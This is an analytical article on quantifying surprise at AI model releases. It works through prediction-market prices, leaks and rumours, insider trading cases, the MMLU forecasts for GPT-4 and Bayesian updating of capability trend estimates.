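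OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 is a rough real-world example. In *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks*, Miller (2026) tracked Polymarket prices for contracts on the release date. The contract for a release by 23 April stood at 64% a week earlier and at 93% after a leak from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It then rose to 100% (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5*). The total surprise was 0.64 bits, of which 0.54 came in the week of the leak and only 0.10 at the release, though other news that week may have contributed. The contract for a release by 30 April had started the same week at 89%, so by that measure the total surprise was only 0.17 bits.

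### How economists measure the unexpected part of an announcement

Economists face a similar problem with central bank announcements and official statistics, because investors have usually guessed part of the news in advance. For a figure such as monthly employment, researchers can calculate a standardised residual by surveying analysts beforehand, subtracting their median forecast from the published number, and dividing by the typical size of past forecast errors.

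For interest rates they can use market prices instead. The economist Kenneth Kuttner's 2001 method relies on futures contracts whose payout depends on the average US federal funds rate over a calendar month. If the central bank changes its rate on day $d$ of a month with $D$ days, the change affects only the remaining $D-d$ days of that average. The movement in the futures price therefore understates the surprise, and Kuttner scales it up:

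$$\Delta r^{u}=\frac{D}{D-d}\,\big(f_d-f_{d-1}\big)$$

Here $f_d$ and $f_{d-1}$ are the rates implied by the futures price at the end of that day and the day before. Suppose the central bank cuts its rate by 0.25 percentage points on day 20 of a 30-day month, and the implied rate falls by 0.05 points. The unexpected part of the cut is 0.05 × 30/10 = 0.15 points, and investors had expected the other 0.10. Kuttner found that longer-term interest rates responded strongly to the unexpected part of a change and very little to the expected part.

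The subtraction and the short window, which keeps out other news, carry over easily to AI releases, but the scaling is harder. Suppose traders are betting on the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in December, and a model released in June beats expectations by 5 points. The market's median may rise by only 2 points, because traders already thought some model would reach that level by December. To correct for this, an analyst would have to know how long an unexpected lead usually lasts, whereas Kuttner's correction requires only calendar dates.

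Central banks also publish the dates of their meetings, and a rate decision is one number. AI companies choose their own launch dates, so the date is news too, and the results arrive over weeks as evaluators such as METR finish their tests. A one-day window can miss both early news about the date and later test results. For GPT-5.5's release date, it would have captured 0.10 of the 0.64 bits.

Share prices can also react late. Nvidia's shares fell 17% a week after DeepSeek released R1. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (2025), argues that investors were suddenly noticing facts that were already known and misunderstanding other important ones. If he is right, analysts can't use the fall to measure how much new information R1 contained, because it reflects when investors started paying attention.

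### What prediction markets on AI models measure

A typical prediction market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 64 cents therefore suggests a probability of about 64%, though fees, risk and having money tied up until the outcome is known can affect the price.

Contracts with different deadlines together give a probability distribution over release dates. In late November 2025, ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, reported the odds of Google releasing Gemini 3.0 Flash as 1% by the end of the month, 9% by 15 December and 91% by 31 December. The last two figures imply an 82% chance of a release in the second half of December, so a release then would have a surprisal of 0.29 bits.

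Release dates reveal little about how good a model is. The contracts that come closest to measuring quality usually depend on a leaderboard. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* reproduces the rules of a group of markets from 2025 that attracted $7.5 million in trading. The winner was the company whose model had the highest score on Chatbot Arena at noon on 31 August. On that site, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. The rules used the ranking without "style control", the site's adjustment for features such as length and formatting. Alphabetical order would settle a tie, so Google would win if it tied with OpenAI for first place.

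A price in this market reflected traders' beliefs about voters' tastes, rival releases before the end of the month, and one setting on a web page. The market also concerned only rank, so a company can release a model that is much better than anyone expected and still lose first place by one point.

Markets on a model's score would be more useful, and a few exist. Orrery's *Will the next Google Gemini Flash model added to the Arena Leaderboard* shows one from August 2026 on whether the model would start with a score of at least 1490. The price was 81 cents, which implies a surprisal of 0.3 bits for a yes and 2.4 bits for a no. But the market had only $828 of liquidity, roughly the money available to trade against, so a single trader could have moved the price a long way. Orrery labels price discovery as unreliable when liquidity is below $1,000.

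Rules about what counts as a release also cause problems. Polymarket's contracts on GPT-5 covered any product named GPT-5 or recognised as GPT-4's successor. According to Struct's *Will GPT-5 be released on August 5?*, an open beta or an open waiting list would count as a release, but a closed beta would not. By that standard, Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview when it gave selected partners access in April 2026, although the partners were already using the model and outsiders were arguing about its abilities.

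Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a dispute over this distinction, in a bet on the launch of Polymarket's own US platform. The company had opened the platform to a small group of testers in November, and traders disagreed about whether that made it "live". The question went to a vote. When a rule is this unclear, the price is partly a forecast of how people will interpret it.

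### The prices around GPT-5's launch

Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, traders put the chance of a release by 10 August at 75%. Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* attributes the rise in the odds to a podcast appearance by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, his comments on X, and leaks to the press. At that probability, the release had a surprisal of 0.42 bits.

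Confidence in the 75% depends on how many people were trading. The market on a release by 10 August had about $3 million in volume and 1,481 traders, according to Struct's *Will GPT-5 be released by August 10?*. The market on a release on 5 August itself had 108 traders and $24,000 in volume. An analyst who wants to know which day people expected has to rely on single-day markets like this one, whose prices are much weaker evidence.

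Wildeford noted soon after the launch that GPT-5 had a slight lead over Google's Gemini on Chatbot Arena, but the August quality market resolved in favour of Google, as Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* records. GPT-5 may have led the ranking under one style setting and trailed under the other, or the scores may have changed later in the month.

Accrue's list of leading traders shows average purchase prices for OpenAI shares ranging from about 16 to 52 cents. For someone who treated these prices as the probability of an OpenAI win, its defeat had a surprisal of about 1.1 bits at the highest price and 0.25 bits at the lowest. The purchases are undated, so they can't show how far the price moved when people first tried GPT-5. Measuring that would require minute-by-minute prices from launch day, which would still only reflect surprise about a leaderboard. Neither market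 covered the model's time horizon, which was on trend.

### The Claude Mythos leak

In March 2026, a leak exposed Anthropic's draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, reports that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store, where two security researchers independently found them. The software behind Anthropic's blog made uploaded files public unless somebody changed a setting, and the company blamed human error.

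| Date in 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|
| 26 March | The draft announcement, and Anthropic's confirmation that it was testing the model |
| 27 March | What appeared to be the full text of the draft, in two versions |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview, for selected partners only |
| 8 May | METR's estimate of its 80% time horizon, 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version |

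From 26 March, anyone following the news could know that Anthropic had finished training a model larger and more expensive to run than its Opus models. The draft described "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, and put the model far ahead of all others in cybersecurity. It also outlined a slow release, starting with organisations defending their own software. The model's name was still uncertain. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that the two versions of the draft differed only in the name, which was Capybara in one of them.

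The passages that Nolan quotes contain no benchmark scores, and praise alone is weak evidence because a company would probably praise most of its new models. Suppose a reader thought there was a 30% chance that Anthropic's next model would be well ahead of the trend. If the company would write "dramatically higher" about 90% of such models and 60% of ordinary ones, the phrase should raise the reader's probability only to 39%. The news of a larger and more expensive class of model was probably better evidence, since a company could less easily say that about an ordinary update.

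Later results supported the leaked draft's claim about cybersecurity, where Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend. But Fable 5's general capability was close to the trend, so a reader who took the leak as a sign of a large jump in every area would have expected too much, even though the draft described a real model that Anthropic had confirmed.

Forecasts can also fail to reflect public information. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the 80% time horizon weeks after the leak and the preview, yet the median expert's figure for the end of the year was barely above what METR soon measured for Mythos. Some panellists may have followed the news and doubted that strength in cybersecurity would carry over to METR's tasks. Whatever the reason, an analyst can't assume that forecasters expected a result just because newspapers had reported a clue to it.

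Five days after the Mythos story, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*. Because the two accidents happened within a week, any survey of expectations about the company needed to record the date of each answer.

### How rumours turn a good result into a disappointment

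A false rumour lowers surprisal at first and raises it again later. Suppose a forecaster expects a new model to score 70 on some test, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The forecaster then hears a rumour that the model scored about 85 and thinks it is 60% likely to be true, so the mean forecast rises to 79. The model scores 74.

The result is good against the original forecast, at one standard deviation above the centre, but it is 5 points below the average of the forecast made after the rumour. The surprisal for a one-point band rose from 4.0 bits before the rumour to 5.4 bits after it, because the forecaster gave the rumour only a 40% chance of being false. The rumour therefore contributed −1.3 bits and the release 5.4, so the total is still about 4.0.

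The forecaster is right to lower their estimate of the model from 79 to 74 on launch day, but most of that drop corrects a mistake about the rumour. Over the whole period, they should slightly raise their estimate of AI progress, because 74 is better than the 70 they originally had reason to expect. Someone who compares the result only with the 79 forecast just before launch may wrongly conclude that progress has slowed.

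Hype raised expectations for GPT-5, as rumours had for GPT-4. OpenAI promoted the launch with a picture of the Death Star from *Star Wars*. *GPT-5s Are Alive* called the model "good, but not great". Wildeford thought it should disappoint only people with unrealistic expectations, and his own forecast supported this. He had predicted a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR's estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes fell at roughly the 30th percentile of that forecast, which is slightly low but unsurprising. He also recalled that OpenAI's o3 had underwhelmed on release after its December 2024 demonstration raised expectations.

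Mowshowitz adds two other causes. People judged GPT-5 as though OpenAI had used far more computing power on it than it did, so they held it to the standard of a much bigger model. The launch also went badly, as users ran into usage limits, found that older models had disappeared, and had to cope with a faulty router, the software that chooses which version of GPT-5 answers a request. Both causes affected what people wrote about the model in its first week but not its benchmark scores, which is one reason to keep first impressions out of a measure of surprise.

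Leaks and hints are also a biased sample. Companies have more reason to hint at good results than at bad ones, and people pass on exciting stories more readily than dull ones. A forecaster who treats rumours as an unbiased sample will expect too much of most launches.

### Cases of trading on inside knowledge

Prediction market prices can also reflect information that isn't public. In the week before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, a few Polymarket accounts bet that the company would release a new language model by 13 December. The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* found that four of them together made more than $13,000. The bets are grounds for suspicion, but they don't prove insider trading. The Deep View's *Prediction markets* asks why anyone with access to OpenAI's plans would risk their job for a few thousand dollars.

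OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not reveal which trades were involved. Wired also described 13 new accounts that bet a total of $309,486 before OpenAI launched its web browser. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* mentions suspicious bets on GPT-5's release date. If insiders helped push the price to 75% before GPT-5's launch, the 0.42 bits calculated from that price understates how much the timing surprised the public.

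The largest case so far mainly concerns bets on Google's list of the year's most popular searches, rather than on model releases. In May 2026 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with fraud and money laundering over these bets, which ABC News describes in *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026). *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. He asked the court in September to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). Dubach writes in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that the same account had earlier made over $150,000 betting on the launch date of Gemini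 3.0, but this claim comes from a personal blog.

The search bets show how much two people's surprise can differ. Dubach gives the market's probability that the singer d4vd would top the list as 0.2%, so the result was a 9-bit surprise for anyone relying on the price. The surprise was close to zero for someone who had already seen Google's data, as prosecutors allege the engineer had. He reportedly paid about 5 cents a share, perhaps because his own purchases drove up the price. A rise from 0.2% to 5% reduces the surprise by 4.6 bits, so one trader's orders could have removed about half of the surprise before Google announced anything.

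Unusual trades are weak evidence of insider knowledge by themselves. ChainCatcher pointed to an account with $14,000 in positions that would pay off fully only if Gemini 3.0 Flash came out in the second half of December, and suggested that its owner knew the schedule. But the market odds of a release in that period were already 82%, so an outsider who thought it slightly more likely than that could have made the same bets.

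### Whether insiders should forecast

A participant in both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's result many months before the public. When they mentioned this in 2023, a reader objected that a prediction market is not a stock market, and that insiders should be encouraged to trade because their knowledge makes the predictions more accurate. The opposing view in that exchange was that employees and outside testers have promised to keep secrets, and a bet can reveal a secret as surely as a conversation can. On this view, such a bet wrongs whoever shared the information in confidence, regardless of the kind of market.

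Gizmodo notes that Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi have courted people with inside information, arguing that insiders supply a signal amid the noise. But OpenAI's policy forbids employees to use confidential information for personal gain on prediction markets, and Google called alleged bets by one of its engineers a serious breach of its rules. Insiders can also make markets less accurate. People who suspect they are betting against someone who knows the answer may stop betting, which leaves fewer traders on questions where no insider has anything to add.

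Insiders' forecasts distort a measure of surprise, even if they are welcome for other purposes. Suppose 19 forecasters each give a result a 5% chance, and a twentieth, who has seen it, gives 100%. The average probability is 9.75%, so the surprisal falls from 4.3 bits to 3.4, although 19 of the 20 people are as surprised as they would have been anyway. The median stays at 5%, but in a market a single insider with enough money can outweigh everyone else.

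By withdrawing from the MMLU question, the participant therefore made the forecasts a more accurate record of what outsiders expected. It also helped that the participant explained the withdrawal only later. If the participant had announced in 2022 that they knew too much to answer, the other forecasters could have guessed that an unpublished model had done remarkably well on MMLU and raised their own forecasts.

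## GPT-4's release in 2023 against forecasts and hype

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives it a score of 86.4% on MMLU, where the previous record was 75.2%. GPT-4 also scored in around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, had scored in around the bottom 10%.

Forecasters had been predicting the best MMLU score since 2021. A month before the release, a blog post called *GPT-4 Predictions* forecast GPT-4's own score. Other people bet on exam grades or spread rumours about the model's size.

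### The MMLU forecasts of 2021 and 2022

Nobody beat 86.4% before 30 June 2023, so GPT-4's score also settled that year's MMLU question for Hypermind, Metaculus and Steinhardt.

| Baseline | Date | Expected score | GPT-4's lead in points | Lead in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind's 2021 pace, continued to June 2023 | August 2021 | 66% | 21 | 1.20 |
| Hypermind median | July 2022 | 72.5% | 14 | 0.88 |
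| Steinhardt's median | July 2022 | 82% | 4 | 0.33 |
| *GPT-4 Predictions* | February 2023 | 79.4% | 7 | 0.50 |
| No change from the record | March 2023 | 75.2% | 11 | 0.74 |

The top row is an estimate that extends the gain the Hypermind crowd expected by June 2022 for another year at the same pace in log-odds. At that pace the record would have reached 86.4% around October 2026, so GPT-4's result came about three and a half years earlier than the 2021 forecast implied. Much of that surprise came before GPT-4, since DeepMind's Chinchilla had reached 67.5% in March 2022, already above the estimate for June 2023.

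By mid-2022 a good forecaster could get much closer. Steinhardt's group noticed that, of the two best models, Chinchilla held the overall record but Minerva did better on the 19 science and mathematics subjects, scoring 75.0% to Chinchilla's 54.9%. Those subjects make up a third of the test, so a model with both strengths would score about 74.2%. Adding 5 points for other known improvements gave 79%. Assuming past progress would slow by a quarter gave 85%. Steinhardt settled on a median of 82%, with quartiles of 77% and 89%, and the Metaculus forecast was very close to his.

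GPT-4's MMLU score of 86.4% was at the 66th percentile of his forecast, a tail surprisal of about 1.6 bits. This slightly overstates how far the model exceeded his expectations, because his forecast included an 18% chance that no major language model would appear in time. Excluding those cases, the score was at about the 58th percentile. He had also expected the gains to come from better general-purpose models rather than methods aimed at MMLU, and GPT-4 set the record with only five worked examples in its prompt.

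Hypermind's forecasters did much worse with the same public information. Their July median of 72.5% was lower than the score Steinhardt calculated for a combination of two existing models, and he said at the time that the median seemed too low. They could revise their forecasts until 14 August, but the result still fell far outside their distribution, so its tail surprisal was more than 4.3 bits, as in 2022.

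Forecasts made in 2022 also underestimated progress on practical tasks. *Language models surprised us* describes an AI Impacts survey from that summer, in which machine-learning experts expected AI to take years to write a high-school history essay or answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. The accuracy of mid-2022 forecasts therefore depended on the forecaster and the question. Someone who had carefully studied the MMLU evidence had little reason to be surprised by the MMLU score, but might still have been badly wrong about essays.

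### The argument over a forecast of 79.4%

*GPT-4 Predictions* forecast GPT-4's MMLU score in three steps. The author first guessed that OpenAI would use 2,000 to 15,000 chips for one to six months, which gave a median of 5.6×10²⁴ operations, about 18 times GPT-3's training compute. The author then used a published formula to calculate the expected loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for a model with 175 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens. Finally, a straight line through five earlier models' results converted that loss into an MMLU score. The post gives 78.9%, but the author later graded the forecast using 79.4%.

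The author called the forecast fairly accurate because the gap of 7 points was only 8.1% of the actual score. A reader objected that the forecast should be judged by the questions GPT-4 got wrong. It implied 20.6% wrong answers, about 50% more than the actual 13.6%. The author replied that students who score 91% and 99% both get an A. Another reader pointed out that if 99% of flights landed safely, there would be dozens of crashes an hour, compared with one a year at 99.99999%.

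The objection is the stronger argument, since percentage error makes almost any forecast of a high score look good. Someone who had repeated the old record of 75.2% would have been off by only 13%. Measured from that record, the forecast covered 4.2 of the 11.2 points that GPT-4 gained, or about a third of the gain when measured in log-odds. The forecast correctly predicted that GPT-4 would set a record but greatly underestimated the size of the gain.

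The post gave no range for the score, so it doesn't show whether the author should have been surprised. The five models in its table are enough to calculate one. They scatter widely around the line, and GPT-4's expected loss was lower than any of theirs, so a standard 90% prediction interval runs from about 60% to 98%. GPT-4's result is at roughly the 79th percentile, a tail surprisal of 2.2 bits. The result was unremarkable by that interval, but the interval is so wide that the method could not predict the score precisely.

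Most of the miss seems to have come from underestimating GPT-4's compute rather than its efficiency. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4 used about 2.2×10²⁵ operations, four times the post's median. Doubling both parameters and training text in the same formula lowers the expected loss from 1.873 to 1.838, and the straight line then gives about 86%. That is probably closer to GPT-4's actual score than the method justifies, since the compute figure is an outside estimate and a straight line cannot hold as scores approach 100%.

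There is also reason to expect errors in the last step, predicting scores from loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that models put on the wrong options. Loss reflects only the probability of the text that came next, so two models with the same loss can assign different probabilities to a particular wrong answer and therefore get different scores.

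### Bets on exams and timelines

The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 labour economics midterm, and it got a D. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan wrote that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. In January 2023 he bet Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, that no AI would get an A on at least five of his six latest midterms by 30 January 2029. Each staked $500, so the bet shows only that Barnett put the chance of an AI succeeding above 50% and Caplan put it below.

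Caplan reports in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 took the same midterm that spring and earned 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. He wrote that a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029 would not have surprised him. If an A and a B were equally likely on each exam in 2029, the chance of at least five As would be 7 in 64, or 11%. After seeing the result, he gave himself a 10% to 15% chance of winning, so Barnett's chance rose from about 11% to between 85% and 90%.

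That is a large change to base on one exam, and Caplan first suspected that his blog post about the D had entered the training data. Friends assured him that it had not. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* addresses the worry more directly, reporting a score of 74 out of 90 on a midterm from autumn 2023, where 50 points earned an A. Barnett also marked the original answers himself, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, and gave them an A, though not by a huge margin. He was an interested party, but he added that he wasn't yet sure current AI could win the bet.

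Barnett was losing another bet at the same time, in which he and Tamay Besiroglu had offered even odds that no more than one of several milestones would happen before 2026. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by*, these included more than 80% on every MMLU subject and more than 90% on MATH without a calculator. Barnett conceded around the time of GPT-4's release, nearly three years before the deadline. His concession is a weak measure of GPT-4's surprise because he said he had changed his mind some months before, partly because of ChatGPT. He also doubted that GPT-4 had passed 80% on all 57 MMLU subjects, since its average was only 86.4%.

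### Rumours and the public on the eve of the release

By January 2023, a chart circulating on Twitter showed GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, as a speck beside a GPT-4 with 100 trillion. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* reports that Sam Altman called the chart "complete bullshit" and that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, posted a parody. OpenAI has not disclosed the real number. Thompson's *GPT 4* (2023) quotes a Semafor report of 1 trillion and lists 1.76 trillion, so the chart's figure was probably 57 to 100 times too high.

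Altman's own hints may have led forecasters who dismissed the wild rumours to expect too little. *GPT-4 Predictions* assumed that GPT-4 would handle only text and would not be much bigger than GPT-3, citing a meetup at which he said both. GPT-4 turned out to accept images, and if either outside figure for its size is right, it was six to ten times bigger than GPT-3.

Altman repeatedly tried to lower expectations in public. In January he said that people were "begging to be disappointed and they will be", because they expected artificial general intelligence (Kahn, 2023). On release day he called the model "still flawed, still limited" (Fortune, 2023). Sceptics also made predictions, some of which could not be scored. For example, *gpt-4 prediction* said that the model would not be very useful, but declined to give numbers on the grounds that this was at best a form of gambling.

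The release date was a mild surprise. In February, Metaculus gave a 50% chance of a release by May and about 93% by the end of the year. If the daily chance of release was constant from mid-February, the May forecast implied about a 23% chance of a release by 14 March, a surprisal of 2.1 bits. The same assumption implies 95% by the end of the year, close to Metaculus's 93%. But some people thought GPT-4 was late. A commenter on *GPT-4* (Robert_AIZI, 2023) had expected it in 2021 because GPT-2 and GPT-3 had come out a year apart.

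Many people had already used GPT-4 before its release. On release day, Microsoft confirmed that its Bing chatbot had been running an early version for five weeks. Until then, according to Neowin, the company had mentioned only its own Prometheus model and a "next-generation" model from OpenAI. GeekWire described the use of GPT-4 as largely assumed but never confirmed. Bing's early users had therefore tried the model without seeing its test scores, and most could not be sure which model they were judging. *GPT-4 Predictions* probably appeared after the Bing version was in use.

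The public's surprise at GPT-4 can't be reduced to a single figure, because nobody recorded a probability distribution for the public's expectations. People who believed the chart showing GPT-4 with 100 trillion parameters had reason to be disappointed. Those who knew only ChatGPT saw a jump from the bottom tenth to the top tenth on the bar exam, but the change in ordinary use was smaller. In OpenAI's comparison on 5,214 prompts, human raters preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's 70.2% of the time. GPT-4 also scored slightly lower than GPT-3.5 on the AMC 10, a school mathematics competition, and stayed in the bottom 5% on competitive programming.

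Close followers of the field disagreed too. The commenter who had expected GPT-4 in 2021 found it close to what they expected in the days before release. In the same discussion, the writer Gwern thought it looked like the obvious successor to GPT-3 that one might have predicted in May 2020, not like three years of progress by so many good researchers. Cotra, however, had spoken to many researchers who were surprised by GPT-4's programming and reasoning even after seeing ChatGPT. Her account is second-hand, but it concerns specific abilities, which people unsurprised by the overall trend could easily have misjudged.

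### What OpenAI predicted from smaller models

OpenAI's staff had better evidence than anyone outside. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, they predicted its final loss by fitting a curve to smaller models that they had trained in the same way:

$$L(C)=aC^{b}+c$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $b$ is negative, and $c$ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The smaller models each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI measured loss on its internal code, which was not in the training data, and made the prediction without partial results from the GPT-4 run. According to OpenAI, the prediction was highly accurate.

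Loss says little about what a model can do, so the team also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. For a group of problems $P$, they found roughly that

$$-\mathbb{E}_P\big[\log(\text{pass rate})\big]=\alpha C^{-k}$$

with $\alpha$ and $k$ positive. To see how this works, suppose a small model has a value of 2 on the left, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 13.5%. If $k$ is 0.2, a thousand times more compute multiplies that value by about a quarter, to 0.5, and the typical pass rate rises to 61%.

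OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions of GPT-4's performance before training finished. The published chart shows that the prediction for the third-easiest group closely matched the result. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The method left out the 15 hardest problems because it works only where small models succeed often enough to measure their pass rates. But a larger model is most likely to surprise people on problems that every small model fails. Some abilities also do not improve smoothly. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a past bet was a good one regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had become worse as they grew. GPT-4 reversed this trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have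 wrongly predicted a further decline.

OpenAI published no advance forecast for GPT-4's MMLU or bar exam scores, and it gave no intervals for the forecasts it did publish, so outsiders cannot calculate a surprisal for its staff. The staff were evidently almost unsurprised by the model's loss and only slightly surprised by its results on most of the coding problems. Any surprise at its other results came well before launch, because GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, the same month Hypermind closed its MMLU question.

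### Metaculus's dates for general AI

GPT-4 might also have changed how soon people expected AGI. Metaculus had two questions on this. The easier one required a single system that could, among other things, do the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam and explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder one added robotics and a two-hour test in which judges try to expose the machine. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the medians shortly after the release:

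| Question | Early 2022 | Shortly after GPT-4's release |
|---|---|---|
| Easier definition of AGI | October 2042 | January 2026 |
| Harder definition of AGI | Mid-2057 | October 2031 |

Little of this movement can clearly be attributed to GPT-4. In the comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Chris_Leong, 2023), readers plotted the forecasts for the harder question and found that the predicted dates had drifted later through 2021, then reversed sharply around the start of 2022. One reader saw a steep fall early that year, before the release of ChatGPT or GPT-4, followed by a nearly flat stretch. The easier question also grew from about 20 participants to 747 over its lifetime, so some of the change may reflect new participants rather than forecasters changing their minds.

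Comparing forecasts from just before and just after the release is more useful than comparing them over a longer period. A commenter on Robert_AIZI's post did this by eye for six Metaculus questions and found that the predicted dates had moved earlier on four. That suggests some surprise, but without exact figures it's impossible to separate GPT-4's effect from the forecasts' ordinary movement.

### GPT-4 on later scales

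The Epoch Capabilities Index did not exist in 2023, so it can only score GPT-4 in hindsight. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* gives it 122, which ranks first of the five models tracked at its release and 187th of 248 now. The index includes too few earlier models to establish a trend from before March 2023 for comparison. An earlier version of the index gave the same model 126. Non-reasoning models typically gain 6 points a year, so the four-point revision equals eight months of progress, though other models' scores may have changed too.

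GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports a median stay of about seven weeks since then. This long lead is good evidence that GPT-4 was far ahead of its competitors, but weaker evidence that it beat expectations, since a long lead can also mean that rivals were slow.

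GPT-4 looks ordinary on METR's time horizon. Its 50% horizon was about five minutes. Epoch AI estimates that this was 36 times GPT-3's and judges the increase consistent with the long-run trend. A 36-fold gain takes about 36 months at one doubling every seven months, and the two models came out roughly 33 months apart, so GPT-4 was about three months ahead of the trend. Nobody could have used this trend as a baseline at the time, because Kwa and colleagues published it two years later and fitted it partly to GPT-4 itself.

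## How a measured surprise should change forecasts of later progress

A model that beats its baseline may show that AI is improving faster than people thought. It may also be an unusually good model on an unchanged trend, or the forecaster may have made a mistake. These explanations imply different forecasts for the next model, so a forecaster should rarely add the whole residual to later forecasts.

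### Weighting the residual

Suppose a forecaster expects the best score on some index to rise by $\mu$ points a year, with a standard deviation of $\tau$. Individual releases scatter around the true path with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, which includes measurement error. After $t$ years a new model beats the forecast by $d$ points. If the true rate is $r$ and this release's own scatter is $\varepsilon$, then

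$$d=(r-\mu)\,t+\varepsilon$$

If both uncertainties follow bell curves, Bayes' rule makes the most probable rate the one that minimises

$$\frac{(r-\mu)^2}{\tau^2}+\frac{\big(d-(r-\mu)t\big)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

The left-hand term penalises rates far from the forecaster's earlier belief, and the right-hand term penalises rates that fit the new result badly. Setting the derivative to zero gives the new estimate:

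$$\hat r=\mu+w\,\frac{d}{t},\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2t^2}{\tau^2t^2+\sigma^2}$$

The weight $w$ is the share of the residual's variance that comes from uncertainty about the rate, so it falls towards zero as the scatter grows.

Suppose a forecaster expects the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to rise by 14 points a year, with a standard deviation of 3, and releases scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. After half a year, a model scores 5 points above the forecast. Uncertainty about the rate contributes 3² × 0.5² = 2.25 to the forecast's variance and scatter contributes 9, so the forecast's standard deviation was √11.25, or about 3.4 points, and the standardised residual is about 1.5. The weight given to the surprise is the share of the variance that comes from uncertainty about the rate, 2.25/11.25 = 0.2. A lead of 5 points in half a year is 10 points a year, so the estimated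 rate rises by 0.2 × 10 = 2, from 14 to 16. The standard deviation of the estimated rate falls only from 3 to 2.7.

The same 5-point lead can justify very different revisions:

| Scatter | Time since the forecast | Weight | New estimate of the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 6 months | 0.50 | 19.0 |
| 3 points | 6 months | 0.20 | 16.0 |
| 6 points | 6 months | 0.06 | 14.6 |
| 3 points | 3 months | 0.06 | 15.2 |
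| 3 points | 12 months | 0.50 | 16.5 |

A scatter of 3 points is realistic for the newest models, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for a record on the day Claude Fable 5.2 was released corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.9.

The forecaster also has to decide whether later models will keep the rest of the lead. The new rate accounts for only 1 point of the model's 5-point lead at six months. If the other 4 points are specific to this model, the year-end forecast rises by only 2 points, from 14 above the starting score to 16. The new model is already 12 above the starting score, so the expected gain in the second half of the year is just 4 points. But if the 4 points come from a method that every later model will use, the year-end forecast should be 20 above the starting score. On the ECI, one record's distance from the trend has hardly predicted the next one's, which weakly favours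 the lower forecast.

The formula gives a big surprise the same weight as a small one, which is wrong if the trend can break. Suppose the forecaster had put a 5% chance on the rate doubling to 28 points a year. A model 5 points above the old trend would raise that chance to 12% and the expected rate to about 17. A model 10 points above it would raise the chance to 75% and the expected rate to about 26, whereas the formula gives 18.

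Testing for a break is easier with many releases than with one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several trends, some linear and some accelerating, to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. A forecaster who kept applying a small fixed weight to each release would have adjusted to that change slowly.

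### When the forecaster was wrong

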